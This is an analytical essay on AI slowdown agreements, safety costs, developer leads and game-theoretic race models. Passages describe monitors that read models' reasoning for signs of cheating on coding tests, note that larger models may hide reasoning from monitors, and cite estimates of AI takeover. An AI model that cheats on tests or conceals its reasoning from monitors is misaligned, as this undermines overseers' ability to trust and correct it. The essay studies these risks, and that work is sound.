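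The obvious answer is to exempt small developers and regulate only companies that can afford to have their systems tested. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly proposed covering only systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and come from five to ten American firms.

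EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks objected to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundredth of the computing behind leading models. A cutoff that low could well apply to smaller firms. But Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability and would let a qualified agency set them, Diario TI reports. His essay gives no values for these thresholds. Congress could address this part of Sacks's objection by choosing a higher cutoff.

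The exemption would be hard to keep, though. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in a little over four years. Small firms could then build models that only the largest firms can build now. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates already worry about small models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Lawmakers would have to either regulate small firms or leave dangerous models unregulated. Sacks's objection is therefore more serious for a permanent system than for its first few years.

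Townhall prefers liability to audits because the cost of liability depends on what a product does. Amodei wants to keep liability as well. Liability is fairer to small companies, but it works poorly for the largest dangers because no company can pay for damage that far exceeds its assets.

Sacks doesn't mind if the leading companies slow down. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" without waiting for Washington, because their two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and customers want reliable models anyway. Calling it a duopoly underrates Google. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November and claims that the newest ranks first on an index of coding ability. If Google is that close, the other two companies can't control the pace of frontier development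 by themselves. Sacks also suggested that the pair agree not to build superintelligence, which is the kind of promise between competitors that worries antitrust lawyers.

An agreement could protect incumbents even if compliance cost nothing. Under MIRI's treaty, nobody could train a model above the limit, but companies that already had one could keep selling it. Those companies would have to give up their plans for growth, but no newcomer would have the chance to build anything better.

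### Giving too much power to the enforcers

The technologist Ramez Naam thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI. He called the usual remedies "a risk factor for totalitarianism or concentration of power" in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam 2026). He would rather have many competing developers use their AIs to check one another's, with broad access so that people can defend their own systems.

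Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies the future of free societies, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that AI could make such concentration worse than ever before. He observes that rulers have always needed soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, and so have needed much of their consent. If machines can do the fighting, the paperwork and the work that funds the state, rulers may need hardly anyone. An agreement that reserves the best systems for governments or a few licensed companies could therefore give them more power than regulators have over other industries.

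Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He has some reason for concern. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused a Defense Department contract unless the department promised not to use its technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain threat, and Anthropic sued. A government that could also block Anthropic's next model would have more leverage in such a dispute.

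But the government can intervene even without a new law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The paper cites two legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Competition without an agreement can also concentrate power, which is what Naam fears an agreement would do. MIRI fears that the winner of such a competition might control superintelligence alone.

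Naam said he would reconsider if he really believed that one AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. If each of 20 independent developers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

More developers make this worse unless their systems can stop one another's failures. Naam hopes they could, and he and treaty supporters disagree mainly about whether such defence would work.

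Every enforceable agreement gives someone the power to stop others, so this objection applies to all of them to some degree. It is much stronger against Plan A, whose inspectors could read most of what people ask AI to do, than against an agreement that only tracks chips. It is weak against embedded evaluators who report what they find but can't give orders.

### Delaying cures and growth

Reason magazine argues that a moratorium would be "disastrous for the human race". It cites a nineteenth-century cartoon of a lineman burning to death among electric wires, and argues that banning electricity in 1889 would have been a mistake. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, has just as much hope for AI. He thinks it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, but he still wants to slow down.

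The cost of waiting could be enormous. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, and that a slowdown puts this off by its full length. Each year of delay then costs 30 million lives. If the catastrophe that the slowdown might prevent would kill all 8 billion people alive, a delay of D years saves more lives than it costs when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

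30 million × D / 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points for each year.

| Delay | Deaths that AI would have prevented | Reduction in risk needed to make up for them |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 7 million | 0.09 percentage points |
| 2 years | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |
| 30 years | 900 million | 11 percentage points |

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and thought they should probably slow down now. If he is right, and a takeover would kill everyone, a two-year delay would be worthwhile even if it only reduced the risk from 50% to 49%. But if the total risk is below 0.75%, no two-year delay is worthwhile by this measure. Sacks doubts that the danger is nearly as great as Christiano says. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in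 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

Counting only people now alive favours going fast, because it leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity went extinct. The calculation probably also overstates the harm from delay. People could keep using existing models during a slowdown, and Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast". Plan A would have huge numbers of expert-level systems at work by the mid-2030s. Still, any agreement that holds back capability will delay some benefits, and the loss is far greater for a halt lasting decades than for Amodei's proposed wait.

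### When answering one objection makes another worse

Every agreement that restrains capability has problems with enforcement and delay. Better design can reduce two other problems, the advantage to cheaters and the burden on small companies, but fixing one problem can make another worse. Closer inspection would reassure McBride and Thierer but alarm Naam. An exemption for small developers would please Sacks but leave more models unchecked. A short delay would protect the benefits of AI but give researchers less time to make it safe.

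Some critics also give one objection so much weight that the others hardly matter. Ball wrote that no amount of scientific discovery or economic growth would be worth the lasting loss of individual autonomy. Someone with that view can't reject an agreement merely because it delays cures. They would have to ask whether people would be freer under the agreement or after a race.

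## How much safety costs compared with the leads developers hold

A developer whose lead is long enough to cover the safety tax can take precautions without anyone else's agreement, and can ignore most disputes about treaties, antitrust law and enforcement. The case for negotiation therefore depends heavily on how large the tax is and how long developers' leads are.

A safety precaution can make a model less capable, increase the computing power it uses, or delay it. Researchers have measured the first two effects in experiments, but the evidence on delays is mostly estimates and companies' reports about themselves.

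### Lost capability

*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid the problem, defines the tax on a model's reasoning exactly. Let J₀ be the model's score on reasoning tasks before safety training and J₁ its score afterwards. The tax is

max(0, J₀ − J₁),

which is the size of the drop, if there is one. A model that improved with safety training, as InstructGPT seemed to in 2022, would simply have a tax of zero.

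The drop can be large. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, an open model already trained to reason at length before answering, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The refusals followed a short, fixed line of thought in one version of the data, DirectRefusal, and a long chain of reasoning in the other, SafeChain. They tested the model on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions, and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful requests it answered harmfully.

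| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal removed almost all the harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the model's score by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as it had before that training. On a second model, made by DeepSeek, SafeChain lowered the science score by just one point and reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On a third, the score fell by eight points and harmful answers became slightly more common.

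These numbers are rough. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's apparent ten-point loss there is a difference of three answers. The SafeChain paper had reported improved reasoning on some tests, which Huang and colleagues could not reproduce. The safety training was also simple and took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. A frontier developer can be much more careful, so the experiment is better evidence that careless safety training weakens reasoning than that all safety training does.

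Researchers have since looked for gentler methods. Some freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning while they train the rest. Others train on shorter chains of reasoning, which can give a better trade-off, according to the review in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). An older method, model merging, blends a model's parameters from before and after alignment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that such methods reduce the loss but leave a slight one. The survey also defines the safety tax as something that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which assumes that no method can avoid it. *SAVeR²* has the better definition, because it allows for a method that causes no loss.

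### Extra computing

Some precautions leave the model unchanged and add a second system to monitor it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check users' requests and Claude's answers, and block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version needed 23.7% more computing power than Claude alone, which Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* described as "minimal additional cost". A year later, the company's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that the overhead, together with the refusal of some harmless requests, had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

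Their successor adds about 1%. They began with a stronger classifier that reads both sides of a conversation together, which made the system about 50% more expensive. Then they put a smaller classifier, about a third as expensive, in front of it. The small one reads everything and passes on only the suspicious conversations, about a tenth of the total. Together the two cost

1/3 + 1/10 ≈ 43%

as much as using the strong classifier on everything. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that Claude has already produced while writing its answer, so screening costs almost nothing. With other improvements, the finished system was 40 times cheaper than the strong classifier alone. The published figures roughly agree with one another, since 23.7% × 1.5 / 40 is about 0.9%.

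The share of harmless requests refused also fell, from 0.38% to 0.05%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Paid testers found the new system harder to get around than the old one, so these reductions did not come from weaker protection. This is the best evidence so far that engineers can almost eliminate a safety tax, partly by concentrating compute-intensive checks on the few cases that need them.

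But the 1% is Anthropic's own figure, for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a small model. More importantly, the classifiers stop people from misusing a model but don't improve the model's aims, so the 1% doesn't measure how much alignment would add to the cost.

OpenAI has studied a precaution closer to that problem, which is keeping a model's written reasoning useful to whoever monitors it. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, had one model read another's reasoning and look for signs of, for example, cheating on a coding test. They scored the result as

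(share of bad behaviour caught) × (share of good behaviour cleared).

A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25. One that catches 90% of the bad behaviour and clears 90% of the good scores 0.81.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares models of several sizes at equal levels of capability. It finds that a developer can often replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model performs about as well and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power for each answer. The paper calls this a monitorability tax and describes the loss of capability as small, without summarizing it as a single percentage. The comparison ignores the time users spend waiting for the slower answer. The researchers also trained each model only once, and one model didn't fit the trend, so chance may have affected the results.

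### Lost time

Extra computing for safety costs money, but it helps a rival in capability only if it also delays the developer's next model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains why the delay may be short. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power the last one took, so a developer that gives up even a large percentage of its computing loses only a modest amount of time.

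An estimate from IFP, a policy group, makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as their Chinese rivals, and IFP thinks this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. A developer that needs a fraction T more computing for the same result then falls behind by

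3.25 × log₂(1 + T) months.

| Extra computing needed | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 2 days |
| 10% | 2 weeks |
| 23.7% | 1 month |
| 100% | 3¼ months |
| 1,000% | 11 months |

If the tax stays at 10%, the developer remains two weeks behind where it would have been, but does not lose another two weeks every year. It would fall somewhat further behind if having less computing also meant running fewer experiments and finding fewer improvements. The table applies the tax to all of a developer's computing, so it overstates the delay from classifiers, which run only when customers use the model. Customers may still leave over a higher price, as Leike feared.

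In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion about safety laws. He estimated that testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost a developer $25 million, a thousandth of his lowest figure for training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the true cost nearer to 1% of the cost of training. He added another 1% for stricter rules later. The combined 2% would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing to about 9.8-fold. He equated the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so by his figures the laws would shorten that lead by three to six days.

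Alexander's conversion would make the delays in the table up to about twice as long, but they would still last only a few days. His argument covers laws that require companies to test their models, publish their safety policies and report dangers, but not a law that makes them wait, as Amodei's would. Anthropic, which has put off training its next model by six weeks, expects smaller research projects to make up for part of the delay, UA.News reports. Amodei still called the six weeks "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker.

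Delay also costs revenue. Dean Ball, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), pointed out that a developer earns back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. If that period lasts 16 weeks and revenue is spread evenly across it, a developer that delays by six weeks loses more than a third of that revenue, because competitors determine when the period ends. If they all delay by six weeks too, the developer still gets its full 16 weeks, but they start later.

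### How the tax may change with capability

All these measurements come from models that people can still control fairly well. *Safety tax functions*, an October 2024 post by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt in his newsletter *Strange Cities*, offers a way to think about what might happen later. It treats the safety tax as varying with how capable a technology has become.

Cotton-Barratt distinguished problems that people solve once from problems that keep returning. Fire-resistant materials also work in much larger buildings than the ones their inventors had in mind. Computer security is different, because each advance in computing gives attackers new ways in. Most technologies have something of both. To compare them, let C be the total that developers have invested in capability so far, and let S(C) be the total investment in safety that they need at that point, in the same units. The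 safety tax is

S(C) / C.

If researchers solve the problem permanently, S stops growing and the tax falls towards zero as C rises. If the problem keeps returning, the tax may settle at a constant level. Cotton-Barratt expected a typical tax to rise to a peak first.

An invented example shows why the peak matters.

| Invested in capability | Safety investment needed | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
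| 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

After the first two levels, the developer would have to spend 795 units on safety while it spent 900 on capability, and a rival that skipped the safety work could overtake it before the tax fell to 10%. Somebody who had measured the tax only at those two levels would reasonably have concluded that it was low. A method can pass Christiano's test, which is whether the tax eventually falls towards zero, and still have a very high tax before then.

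Cotton-Barratt thought that the investment needed to keep AI safe would probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, a judgement that no experiment can yet check. He also noted that the amount needed depends on how much risk people will accept, and that for AI the range of possible amounts may be very wide because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

Trends in the cost of safety are mixed. The extra compute needed to run Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to about 1% in roughly a year, while Claude improved. Monitoring may become more expensive, because larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But in two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, did not make the model's reasoning noticeably harder to monitor. All these results are compatible with MIRI's claim that nobody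 can yet build a safe superintelligence, because precautions can be inexpensive for today's models even if no amount of spending could yet make a superintelligence safe.

### How long the leads are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into a single index of capability. In May 2026 its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was three months in an earlier edition of the comparison.

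How far open-weight models lag depends on the test. They were about seven months behind at interpreting photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also said private tests might overstate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside companies whose copies may work less well.

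A frontier developer's nearest rival is usually another American company. Freedom Bunker reported that Amodei wrote in November that those companies are rarely more than a few months apart. China is further behind. Epoch puts the average gap at about seven months, based on model release dates. ChinaTalk adds two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often delay releasing their best models. The total of about nine months is consistent with Amodei's range of six to twelve months.

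Leads can also shrink suddenly. In written answers to Congress, Anthropic (2025) estimated that DeepSeek's R1 model had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six. R1 matched American models in mathematics but was behind in other kinds of reasoning and in science, so a single figure leaves out how much the lead varied by field. Still, a company that had planned to use a year of that lead for safety work would have had to change its plans at once.

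### What a lead can pay for

In the earlier formula, a lead of L months lasts for L/t months if the leader slows down by a fraction t and its rival doesn't. With a three-month lead, it looks like this:

| Slowdown | Months until the rival catches up | Months of progress the leader makes meanwhile | Extra months for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

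The last column is always the same. While the rival catches up, the leader makes (1 − t)L/t months of progress, so the extra time is

L/t − (1 − t)L/t = L.

A small slowdown makes the lead last much longer than a large one would, but the total time available for safety stays the same. A developer that is three months ahead can delay its work by three months in total before it loses its lead, whether all at once or a little at a time.

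By this measure, a lone frontier developer can afford quite a lot of extra computing. The overhead of the 2025 classifiers, even if it applied to everything the developer did, would use up about one month of a three-month lead. The developer could accept a tax of about 90% on all its computing before the lead was gone, or roughly 30% to 80% with Alexander's less favourable conversion. It can't afford much waiting. If a law slowed all American developers equally, the nearest unrestrained rivals would be Chinese, and there would be about seven to nine months to spend. Neither amount covers the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research, so a slowdown on that scale needs either a longer lead or a rival who slows down too. (Greenblatt's estimates for a single company with a lead and for the US government reflect the same difference.)

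The formula assumes that the rival makes its progress independently, which isn't true of Chinese companies. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They distill American models, use methods that others have already proved, and buy training data that has become cheaper since American companies first paid for it. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. The help should also shrink as they catch up, because they will have less to copy. ChinaTalk concluded that the United States could slow down and lose some of its lead, but probably not all of it.

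American companies are also trying to prevent the copying. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects copiers to find ways around them. Agentic coding is especially hard to protect, since a customer can see the actions a model takes even when its reasoning is hidden. If the defences worked, China would fall further behind, but its progress would also depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would do less to slow it. Counting both the benefit of the defences and the effect of a slowdown in full would therefore overestimate how long the lead lasts. Neither does much to hold back another American frontier developer, which has its own chips and research.

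The effect of AI speeding up AI research is harder to allow for. Epoch's four-month figure is the time open-weight developers have recently taken to match the leaders. If AI began to do much of the research and doubled their speed, they would close the same gap in two months. The leader might get that help first and pull away, but it would then give up more capability for each month it waited. Past leads are therefore an unreliable guide to the period when Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to be highest.

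Governments may also refuse to use their lead to slow down. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that nobody Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer to how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. The policies they supported implied that a bigger lead is always better. If a government has a lead of L months and insists on staying at least M months ahead, it can use only L − M months for safety. With a seven-month lead and a six-month minimum, it can use one month.

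## When rivals gain from keeping an agreement

If a developer's lead is shorter than the delay its precautions cause, or its government won't let it use that lead, it needs its rivals to slow down too. The rivals may promise to, but each might then gain by breaking the promise. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when a rival would gain by doing so.

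### A worked game

The numbers in this illustrative game are invented. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Without knowing the other's choice, each decides whether to be careful or to race.

| Choices | Chance of disaster | Who wins if there is no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5% | Even odds |
| One races | 25% | The racer, 90% of the time |
| Both race | 40% | Even odds |

If there is a disaster, nobody wins the prize and each developer loses D, whoever was to blame. A developer that loses the race without a disaster gets 0. So when D is 100, going from losing to disaster is as bad as going from winning to losing.

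A developer's expected payoff is

(chance of no disaster) × (chance of winning) × 100 − (chance of disaster) × D.

If both developers are careful, each gets 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.05D, or 47.5 − 0.05D. A developer that races alone gets 0.75 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.25D, or 67.5 − 0.25D. The same method gives the other payoffs.

| A developer's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 47.5 − 0.05D | 7.5 − 0.25D |
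| If it races | 67.5 − 0.25D | 30 − 0.4D |

Racing is the better choice against a careful rival when 67.5 − 0.25D > 47.5 − 0.05D, which means D < 100. Against a rival that races, it is the better choice when 30 − 0.4D > 7.5 − 0.25D, which means D < 150.

If D is below 100, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. With D = 50, each developer would get 45 if both were careful, but each does better by racing, so both race and get 10 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to be careful is worth little unless something punishes the developer that breaks it.

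When D is between 100 and 150, each developer prefers to be careful if the other is careful and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, a coordination game or a trust dilemma. Neither developer is tempted to cheat, but each may race out of fear that the other will. They need less trust as D rises. A developer should be careful only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will be careful when D is 110, but it needs to be only 16% sure when D is 140.

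Above 150, being careful pays whatever the rival does, so a developer that understood its own interests would need no agreement.

Detection can make an agreement hold even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that D is 0 and that a developer caught racing finds its rival racing too, which turns the contest into an even one. If the chance of getting caught is d, the cheat expects 67.5(1 − d) + 30d. That is less than the 47.5 it gets by keeping the agreement when

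d > 20 / 37.5 ≈ 53%.

The worse a disaster would be, the less detection the agreement needs.

| D | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53% |
| 25 | 36% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 75 | 10% |

The threat behind these figures is credible, because racing is the best reply to a racer whenever D is below 150. But detection counts only if it comes early enough for the rival to catch up. How often inspectors could detect racing that early is a separate question.

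A lower safety tax also lowers the thresholds. If a lone racer wins only 70% of the time, they fall from 100 and 150 to 25 and 50. Below about 60%, being careful is always the better choice, even at D = 0. Research that lowers the tax can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which agreements are easy to keep.

### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

Published models differ on which of these games the AI race resembles, mainly because they treat disaster differently. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two economies that each try to maximize their own capability minus some multiple of their rival's. Whoever pauses while the other continues loses ground, so both cut their alignment work to the minimum. The paper leaves disaster out of the formula because it treats domination by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a more distant one. This omission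 makes the result close to an assumption, since racing is also always the better choice in the worked game when D is 0.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, included a shared cost. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In their model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x, less than half, of arriving first. If either accelerates, both pay c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

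(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is a country's average gain from accelerating against a slower rival. If c is larger than this gain, restraint by both countries is stable, but so is a race. Restraint is never the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because both countries then bear the full c anyway. In the worked game, by contrast, a second racer adds to the danger, so caution can be the better choice even against a racer.

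Abraham and her co-authors also let the contest run for many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Suppose that A − B is 100 and x is 10%, so that accelerating would be worth 40 in a single decisive round. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, the higher chance of winning from one round of cheating, before the rival responds, is worth only 2. If AGI has a 50% chance, it is worth 20. Cooperation also becomes easier if the countries earn good returns from careful progress in the meantime. So an agreement that is easy for both countries to keep in its early years may become harder to keep when AGI seems close.

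*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post, uses a simpler model to ask how likely a catastrophe must be. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets 0. A lone builder causes a catastrophe with probability q, which costs it K, and otherwise wins W. It does better to pause alongside a paused rival when

q > W / (W + K).

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, q must exceed 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a developer can't lose to a rival that has stopped. But the worse losing would be, the surer the developer must be that the rival has stopped. The post accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part, and makes no claim about whether politicians could manage them.

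Supporters of an AI race believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that these same beliefs imply the race is dangerous, because it would make great-power war, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely. The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma and that cooperation is achievable.

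This is a good argument against people who count the prize and ignore the danger, but a bigger prize also makes racing more tempting. In the worked game, doubling the prize to 200 doubles the thresholds to 200 and 300, so Katzke and Futerman need the loss from disaster to be large relative to the prize. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extended another model of the race to include shared risks that accumulate, and found that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

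### Leaders and laggards

The worked game treats the developers as equals, but Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled a leading state and a trailing one that each choose to race or pause. They assumed that a pause removes the danger and that a state which wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, but its chances fall if the other races. C is the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win, so in a winner-takes-all contest, C = 1 corresponds to D = 100.

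Their formulas give these thresholds for such a contest, with fairly little luck involved. A state pauses when C is above the figure shown.

| | Evenly matched states | Leader with an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the laggard does | 1.6 | Always pauses |
| Laggard pauses if the leader does | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Leader pauses even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

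When the states are evenly matched, a joint pause becomes stable at a moderate C. When the gap is large, the leader is willing to pause because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard's best chance is to race while the leader is being careful. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever happens and the laggard races. Roussel and his co-authors call this subversion.

In the earlier example of a tie between the United States and China, the leader was harder to persuade because a tie would take away its lead. If a pause instead preserves the lead, the laggard objects because it remains likely to lose. Negotiators would have to find terms between these two.

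In the model, a pause is also easier to sustain when winning brings less of an advantage or when luck plays a larger part. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, and they cite opinion polls, open letters and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 to 2025, and President Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September 2026 counts against their view. The paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

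Whether it is safer for a laggard to catch up depends partly on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners in the hope of overtaking, and the shared risk falls once it has caught up. This complicates Amodei's proposal to widen the American lead with export controls, which might reduce the danger if they left China too far behind to try cutting corners, but might increase it if they left China only slightly too far behind to win safely.

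In the same model, if rivals are refraining from the most dangerous technology, making it safer can tempt them to use it. At D = 120 in the worked game, two developers who trust each other are both careful, and the risk of disaster is 5%. If researchers then halve the danger of racing, to 12.5% when one developer races and 20% when both do, racing becomes the better choice for each developer whatever the other does. Both race, and the risk rises to 20%. Had they been racing already, the same research would have cut the risk from 40% to 20%. Research that makes precautions less burdensome doesn't have this drawback in the worked game, because it reduces the advantage of racing.

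Some evidence from human players suggests that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They didn't know when the race would end. Players who were ahead tended to choose unsafe development less often, while those who were behind had a continuing incentive to choose it. People whose first choice was unsafe were also more likely to choose unsafely later, so an agreement may do more good if it is made before that habit forms.

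*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race with the same step sizes to compare people with AI models. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. Over nine rounds, a player who always chooses unsafe development advances 13.5 steps, compared with nine for a player who never does. Each unsafe choice adds to the risk that the player will lose everything at the end. The leading AI models followed more extreme policies than people did, so simulations that use such models in place of people may be misleading.

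In both games, the risk falls only on the player who takes it, whereas the main worry about advanced AI is that a reckless developer could ruin careful ones too. The experiments are useful evidence of how people react to falling behind, but they don't test whether fear of a shared disaster would make people cooperate.

### What rivals know about each other

An agreement that includes inspections will probably reveal how capable each side's systems are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) argues that this can be dangerous. In its model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of causing one.

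A team values its own safe win at 1, another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, and a disaster at 0. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster, which corresponds to D = 0 in the worked game. An e of 0.5 corresponds to D = 100. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know, as these examples from the model's formulas show.

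| Teams | μ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When two teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety would make a team slightly more likely to win, but it would also make disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, so in these examples it isn't worthwhile. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay in front. At full enmity, its safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the greatest risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

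The last row is an exception to the general pattern, because full information can be safer than private information when enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more than skill. Adding teams usually increases the risk, as the second row shows.

The model leaves out luck, because the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it. If k₁ and k₂ are two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

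e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 99% of the time if m is 10.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small gain in performance matters more. Full information can frighten close rivals into cutting safety, but it can also show distant rivals that they don't need to. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the reassuring effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so full information is safer than private information in less decisive races. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found the opposite at full enmity. The atomic bomb is an example of the danger of secrecy, since the United States pressed ahead partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got.

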